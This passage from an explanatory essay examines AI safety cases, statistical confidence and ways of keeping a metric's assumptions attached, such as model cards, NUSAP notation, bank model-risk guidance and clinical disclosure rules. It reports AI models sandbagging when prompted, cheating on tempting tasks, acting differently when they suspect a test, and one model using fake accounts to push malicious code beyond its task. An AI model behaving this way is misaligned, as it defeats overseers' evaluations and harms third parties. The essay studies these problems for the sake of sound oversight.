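The first premise depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. In the template, the model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To translate that level into a score, testers would ideally give the same tasks to non-experts and apprentices who have only an internet search to help them. But study volunteers do not have an attacker's motives or constraints, so their scores may be misleading. The usual response is to consult experts as well and set the threshold low.

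For the strongest models of 2026, the first premise is hard to defend. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. An AI developer whose model can do this needs a different argument. Goemans and colleagues mention the arguments that safeguards would stop the model (control) or that it would not try to do harm (trustworthiness).

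The second premise can fail because of a poor prompt, missing tools or a broken test. AISI once accidentally set up a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve, so a score of zero on it would give no information about a model's ability. Testers can deal with ordinary faults by trying many prompts and tools, training the model on similar tasks, and letting outsiders review the records.

It is harder to answer the objection that attackers may know something the testers do not. A government, for example, might train the model on a private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues recommend leaving a safety margin. Suppose that apprentices score 40% and the model scores 25%, but that better training would add 20 points, bringing the model to 45%. The model's original score would have exceeded a threshold of 20%, but not one of 30%. Nobody knows beforehand how many points to allow.

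Critics of the third premise can point out that most of the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a hidden string of text in a computer system. A program can mark these automatically, but separate scores for finding a flaw and exploiting it may not show how well a model can combine the two. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on, and the tasks may leave out attack methods that governments keep secret. Outside experts can check the choice of tasks, and government agencies can help with the secret methods.

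Goemans and colleagues also suggest testing the easiest kinds of attack first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works less well if a model's abilities are uneven, as GPT-5's were on METR's tasks.

The template leaves some of its side-claims as assumptions, without evidence. The assumption that all cyberattacks are either conventional or novel is harmless because it is true by definition. Another assumption is that the tests are adequate as long as the tasks and thresholds are. This might be false, so a reader could reasonably ask for evidence.

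The fourth premise is that the model is not sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI has since found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. The standard defence is to train the model on correct solutions, which should bring out any hidden ability. This may not work if the solutions do not suit the model, or if what it learns does not carry over to new tasks.

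The fifth premise is about what happens after testing. Users will connect the model to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it, and a developer that lets people download the model cannot take it back. The template includes monitoring for new kinds of attack, a commitment to revise the case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. But harm could spread faster than the developer reacts, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a successful product. Unlike a test score, which describes something that has already happened, these measures are promises, so their value depends on whether the company keeps them.

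### What 300 clean trials show

Developers often support a premise with a run of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model goes through 300 trials without a dangerous result. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

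When a system has no failures in testing, a rough upper bound on its failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials. So 300 clean trials are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. At a million requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean trials.

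The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios run ten times each, with identical results every time a scenario is repeated, the upper bound is 9.5%.

The other assumption is that the trials are representative of real requests. Suppose 4% of real requests come from skilled attackers, who succeed half the time, and the model never fails with anyone else. Its true failure rate is then 2%. If the 300 trials contain only ordinary requests, the model will pass all of them, and it would also pass 3 million. More trials reduce the uncertainty from chance, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

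As with the backtesting of value-at-risk, a clean record is also much less informative when the failures that matter are rare and severe.

### Combining the premises

An inability argument needs all five of its premises. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.95⁵ = 0.77, or 77%.

Even if readers find each premise convincing, the argument has nearly a one in four chance of containing a false premise. Each premise would need to be about 99% certain to give 95% confidence in all five.

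Independence matters less here than it did for the reactor pumps, because the chance that all five premises are true must lie between 75% and 95% however they are related. It is 75% if no two premises are ever false together, and 95% if they are always true or false together.

A false premise removes the support for the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A 77% chance that the argument holds therefore does not mean that the model has a 23% chance of being dangerous. If the model is harmless in 80% of the cases in which the argument fails, its overall chance of being harmless is 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.8, or about 95%. The safety case provides no evidence for the 80%, so that estimate needs another source.

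### Models that suspect a test

The fourth premise has become harder to defend because models increasingly detect when they may be under test. A model can deliberately behave better during tests, or hide an ability in them, only if it can tell tests from ordinary use.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic used a stricter measure, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The company examined the model's internal activity in audits of its behaviour and, in 43% of the records, found signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three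 earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

These two measures cannot be compared directly, since suspecting a test is much easier than acting on the suspicion. Cheema also objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The change in behaviour matters more for a safety case, because a model that recognises every test but behaves the same whether or not it is being tested poses no problem for the fourth premise.

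Some evidence suggests that a model can behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

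OpenAI's results point the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed them in the opposite direction. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line told Fable both that it was in a test and what the test was about.

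A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

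Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models noticing that they were being tested.

These results make it harder to be 95% confident in the fourth premise, though none of them shows a model hiding an ability. Most concern how models behave, which matters more for an argument that a model is trustworthy than for one that it is incapable. If confidence in the fourth premise falls to 60% and the other four stay at 95%, the chance that all five are true drops from 77% to 49%.

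### How developers state their confidence

The template treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers could give each claim a probability and carry it through the argument. They stated the top-level claim in words because they thought a numerical threshold would imply a precision nobody could achieve. The Reactor Safety Study is a good argument for that choice, but words also have problems.

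Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found this difficult, though the attempt can improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they used language models instead of human experts in a Delphi method, in which a panel gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. But models with similar training may agree because they make the same mistakes, so a reproducible estimate may still be inaccurate.

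Barrett and colleagues also propose ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first and how to report confidence to executives. Prioritizing defeaters is useful even without exact numbers, because if four premises are nearly certain and one is doubtful, more work on the four will hardly raise confidence in the conclusion.

Developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind for their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight numbered claims about the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions when the stakes are high. Only the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, resembles an inability argument. Most of the others are about how likely the models are to be misaligned (to have harmful aims or tendencies) and whether the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were.

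The report expresses confidence in words, calling unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Without numbers, readers can reasonably interpret these phrases differently. One reader might take them to mean 2% and 60%, which leaves a 0.8% chance of misalignment that the safeguards do not contain. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.3%, nearly three times as much.

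In this argument, the safeguards are a second layer, and a catastrophe requires both layers to fail. Adding a layer therefore increases confidence, whereas adding a premise to the inability argument reduces it, because that argument fails if any one of its five premises is false. But layers can share a weakness, as the two pumps did. A model that recognises tests could pass an alignment assessment that it should fail, and could also behave well when the company tests its monitoring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

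Anthropic discloses more of its assumptions than the makers of most of the scores and tools in earlier sections. One of its eight claims is that it has considered enough kinds of threat, which a shorter case might simply assume. In a section on limitations, the company says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger. It also explains its policy on redactions, which limit how much an outsider can check.

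All this is in a document whose limitations section begins on page 67. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicate that in November the system card for Mythos 5.2, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model, presented its update on alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment. This avoids repetition, but readers of the update have to find the earlier assessment to see what the conclusion depends on.

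## Ways of keeping assumptions attached, and whether they work

Anthropic's risk report contains its assumptions, but someone who hears only that the risk is low will not see them. Developers can record a metric's assumptions in a document, include them in the notation for its value, or build them into the software that calculates it. A regulator or employer can also make somebody responsible for checking them.

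### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known document of this kind, the model card, which is a page or two that a developer publishes with a machine-learning model. Its nine sections cover, among other things, who built the model, what data they used, how well it works for different groups of people, and which uses are intended or out of scope. The developer of the invented readmission score would state on its card that the data came from heart-failure patients over 65 at one city hospital, and that the score was for planning home visits, not for deciding who stays another night.

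One of the two sample cards in the paper described Perspective's toxicity score, but researchers still misused the score. A card describes one version of a model, and Perspective kept changing, so the card did not cover later versions.

Many cards are also incomplete. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Most of the popular models had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. This makes sense if they write mainly for other programmers who want to reuse the model, but it leaves users without the information they need to judge when not to rely on it. Reuel and colleagues found similar gaps in benchmarks, where the median had only 10.7% of the documentation their scheme requires.

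A developer may leave a section of the card empty because they don't know what to put there, not because they are hiding something. Someone who adapts a model over a weekend may not know its limitations, and the city researchers could not have put the district hospital's readmission rate on their card. Even a complete card helps only if the person using the number sees it. METR publishes corrections to its time horizons, for example, but the screenshots people have already posted still show the old figures.

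### NUSAP

Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, tried to make the qualifications part of the number. Their notation, NUSAP, has five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The table applies NUSAP to the cheating rate that Gray Swan published for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The figure | 4.1 |
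| Unit | What the figure counts | % of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios |
| Spread | The margin of error | 1.2 to 7.8 |
| Assessment | How far to rely on it | Enough to tell the model from one that cheats half the time, but not to rank it among its closest rivals |
| Pedigree | How people produced the figure, and how well it is accepted | 1, 4, 1, 1 |

The pedigree consists of grades from 0 to 4 for theory, data, acceptance by peers, and agreement among colleagues. Gray Swan's figure gets 4 for data because it comes from experiments, which get the highest grade on Funtowicz and Ravetz's scale. It gets 1 for theory because it is a statistical summary that doesn't rest on an established theory of when agents cheat. The tracker is very new, so 1 seems fair for acceptance too. Agreement among colleagues also gets 1, the grade for an "embryonic field", because testers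 have not yet settled what counts as cheating. A 4 would require agreement from "all but cranks". Another person might reasonably give slightly different grades.

The pedigree covers uncertainty that the margin of error leaves out. The range from 1.2% to 7.8% reflects the limited number of scenarios and runs, but doesn't account for different definitions of cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute uses a different definition, which could produce a rate outside that range for the same agent.

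NUSAP also has gaps. The unit can include the population and the period, and the theory grade gives some idea of the statistical form, but the notation has no place for the purpose or the threshold for action. An employer could therefore still use a credit score to choose staff, even if the credit bureau had written a flawless NUSAP entry for it.

Specialists can work with the NUSAP notation. In 1999 a statistician at the Dutch institute for public health and the environment publicly accused the institute of relying too much on models and too little on measurements. The institute and Utrecht University later developed guidance on uncertainty that drew on NUSAP. Whether such entries lead readers to better decisions is largely untested. The notation also protects a figure only if people copy all of it, and a headline has room only for "4.1%".

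### Range checks, warnings and expiry dates

Software can enforce a condition even if the user has never heard of it. A calculator for the readmission score could be set to give no result for a patient aged 60, or for anyone without heart failure. Such a check is easy to add and much harder to overlook than a card. But it would not help the district hospital, where every patient in the example meets both conditions. The problem there is the base rate, which is not one of the five inputs.

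To detect that problem, the software would have to record what happened to the patients. The score predicts 24 returns among the district's 100 patients, but only 12 come back. If the predictions were right and the patients' returns were independent of one another, a total of 12 or fewer would occur only about once in a thousand times. A program that compared the two totals could therefore warn the hospital after its first hundred patients, but it would need complete records. If half of the returning patients went to a different hospital, the program would count the same 12 returns and might wrongly adjust an accurate score.

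For AI evaluations, Gilda and Gilda propose that every score come with a statement of its scope, such as the task, language, kind of model and date. They also want evaluation programs to issue warnings that other software can read, for example when a sample is too small. These warnings are only as reliable as the program that issues them. Gilda and Gilda learned this from their own program, which had recorded every failed script as a success because of a mismatch between two parts written in different programming languages. Their ordinary software tests missed the error, and they found it only by examining the database.

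A score's expiry date depends on the type of evidence behind it. Ratings by crowd workers might be valid for weeks, a controlled study for months, and a formal proof indefinitely. When a score passes its date, its reliability falls to a minimum level that means "uncertain, not disproved", which should prompt somebody to rerun the test.

Gilda and Gilda concede that a team could game these dates by rerunning a benchmark without changing anything that matters. They reply that each type of evidence also has a ceiling on how much it can count, such as 0.70 for ratings by an AI judge and 0.85 for an automatic measure, and that a new date does not raise the ceiling.

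That answers only part of the objection. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the tasks it has never seen, and always solves tasks whose answers were in its training data. When a fifth of a benchmark has leaked, the model scores

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%.

A year later, half the benchmark has leaked and the developer has retrained the model on newer data. The model is no better at unseen tasks, but it now scores 85%. The developer can replace the expired 76% with this new score, which is still within the ceiling for an automatic measure. Requiring new questions for each new date would prevent this, but it would cost more and make the scores harder to compare over time.

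An expiry date is also a rough substitute for the event that makes a score unreliable. METR's older tasks stopped giving reliable measurements because the best models had become too capable for them, which probably happened sooner than anyone choosing a date in 2025 would have guessed. JPMorgan's value-at-risk limit lost its meaning when the bank changed its model. Software could have stored the limit with the model version it was set for and suspended it when the version changed, so that somebody at the bank had to choose a new one. Gilda and Gilda have not yet tested expiry dates in practice, so it is unclear whether users would rerun the tests or just get used to seeing expired scores.

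### Bank supervisors' guidance on model risk

A duty can cover the purpose of a score, which is the assumption hardest to check with software. In April 2011 American bank supervisors issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's covering letter attributes model risk mainly to fundamental errors in a model and to people using it wrongly or misunderstanding its limitations and assumptions. Banks were to manage both through "effective challenge", critical analysis by informed people with no stake in the result.

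The guidance was nine months old when JPMorgan introduced the value-at-risk model that halved its reported risk. The bank's reviewers noticed that an analyst was entering data into spreadsheets by hand. They asked for the process to be automated, but approved the model anyway and did not follow up. The guidance called for this kind of review, and in this case the review failed. It is hard to judge the guidance by one case, though, because this failure led to a Senate inquiry, while reviews that stop a bank from misusing a model don't lead to inquiries and are less likely to become public.

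The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April. It says that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and that a bank doing so should consider further analysis and review its controls. People who challenge a model need enough standing in the organisation to get it changed, which JPMorgan's reviewers seem to have lacked. Even if the seller of a model withholds the code or data, sound practice is for the bank to validate the model and monitor its results.

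The duty is now weaker, because the guidance says that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A reviewer who objects to a new use of a credit model can quote the guidance, but can no longer warn that supervisors will criticise the bank just for ignoring it. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, withdrew separate guidance on credit scoring models from 1997.

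The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks must rely on their general risk management for them. That leaves bankers to work out many of the problems themselves, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. In April the OCC said that the supervisors planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

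The case for flexibility is reasonable, since rules written for a regression with twenty inputs may suit a language model badly, and a small bank with two simple models does not need JPMorgan's review department. However, a duty that banks may ignore without criticism works best at banks that would have checked their models anyway.

### The disclosure rule for clinical software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software used in American hospitals, made it a duty to provide documentation. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who paid for the tool, the population it is for, how its developers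 validated it, and how they will maintain it. They also include out-of-scope uses, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

The rule would have covered nearly every condition missing from the discharge coordinator's screen. But it let developers put the information behind a link, so the coordinator could still have seen only "40%" and "HIGH". ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!", but a clinician who takes 40% at face value has no reason to ask.

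ONC soon proposed withdrawing the requirement. *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the withdrawal.

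The final rule, which ONC announced on 26 October 2026, removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still drops the source attributes. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. The changes take effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The $1.55 billion in Pennic's title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it does not show how much the source attributes cost.

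Nonalgorithmic gives ONC's three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and a federal rule against discrimination. The first reason is plausible, because a nurse with a dozen patients is unlikely to read 31 items about a sepsis alert.

Some commenters replied that the information was really for the people who choose a hospital's software and monitor its safety. This is the better argument, though it leaves open how many of them read the information. If a committee had known before buying the first Epic sepsis model that its inputs included antibiotics, it could have asked whether the model was just detecting doctors' own suspicions. The Food and Drug Administration may not check this for the committee, because it doesn't review many of these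 tools as medical devices.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group probably has the bargaining power to get it, but the invented district hospital may not.

Documents written before a tool is in use also cannot contain its results. Nonalgorithmic contrasts the withdrawn rule with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, which means reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI did not. A hospital would need this kind of evidence to check a tool on its own patients, although it is not quite an error rate, since a system may reasonably pass doubtful cases to a person. The figures became public only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for them.

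### Does showing uncertainty lower trust?

Experts who leave out qualifications often worry that the public will stop trusting them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a topic such as immigration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it might be higher or lower.

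People in the five experiments noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. One of the experiments was a preregistered replication on a national sample. Gustafson and Rice (2020) found a similar pattern in their review of other science communication studies, where error ranges and probabilities rarely did harm but reports of disagreement among experts often did.

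Saying that the evidence is weak more clearly reduces trust. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents the spread of COVID-19. Some versions described the quality of the evidence as low, some described it as high, and some did not mention it. People who read that it was low trusted the information less than people who read nothing about quality, by 0.25 standard deviations. If one person were drawn at random from each of these two groups, the one who read nothing about quality would have more trust about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

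People who saw no label responded much like those who read that the evidence was of high quality. This result is the most useful one for anyone building a calculator, because it suggests that users do not treat a missing qualification as a reason for caution. It also means that the label worked, since people should trust weak evidence less.

Presenting a claim as certain can reduce trust later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) gave 328 British adults an announcement that described a vaccine's effectiveness as either certain or uncertain, then gave them conflicting information. Trust fell less among those who had read the uncertain version.

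In these experiments, members of the public answered questions about single facts, and several of the studies come from overlapping groups of researchers at Cambridge. They mostly tested margins of error and quality labels. A note that a score comes from another hospital's patients is a different kind of qualification and might have a larger or smaller effect.

### From noticing a caveat to acting on it

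Disclosing uncertainties can make a message more trusted but less persuasive. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that disclosed risks and uncertainties. Participants found the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly. For COVID-19 vaccines, participants trusted the two messages equally, and the messages made no difference to whether people intended to be vaccinated. An organisation that wants a particular decision may therefore have a reason to leave out the caveats, even if including them would make it look more honest.

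The eye-protection study also measured intentions. In one of its two experiments, people who read that the evidence was low quality said they were less likely to wear eye protection, by 0.18 standard deviations. The other experiment found no clear effect, and neither recorded whether people later wore eye protection.

Better evidence comes from tasks in which decisions have a cost. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to act as the manager of a road maintenance company and decide each day whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. People who were shown the uncertainty in the temperature forecast made better decisions than people shown only the temperature, and they trusted the forecast more.

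The threshold formula explains why. Suppose that salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving an icy road untreated costs $6,000. Salting wastes $1,000 if the road stays clear and saves a net $5,000 if it freezes, so it is worthwhile when the chance of ice is above 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 5,000), or 17%. A manager who sees only a forecast low of 1°C might leave the road untreated, but if the forecast also gives a 30% chance of freezing, the manager should salt it. The probability changes the right decision, and the manager knows how to act on it.

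When people cannot use the extra information in this way, it may not help. In *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted others' incomes with advice from an AI model. Showing them the model's confidence led them to rely on its advice more when confidence was high and less when it was low. This matched their trust more closely to the model's accuracy but did not make their final predictions more accurate, probably because they had little useful information beyond the model's and could do little better than guess when its confidence was low.

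The discharge coordinator could easily be in the same position. A note beside the 40% that reads "based on patients at a city hospital, 2011 to 2013" might make the coordinator trust the score less, but it would not show whether the patient's real risk was 20% or 60%. With the note "at this hospital, about 20% of patients with this score came back", the coordinator would have a figure to compare with the threshold, but somebody at the district hospital would first have to count the patients who returned.
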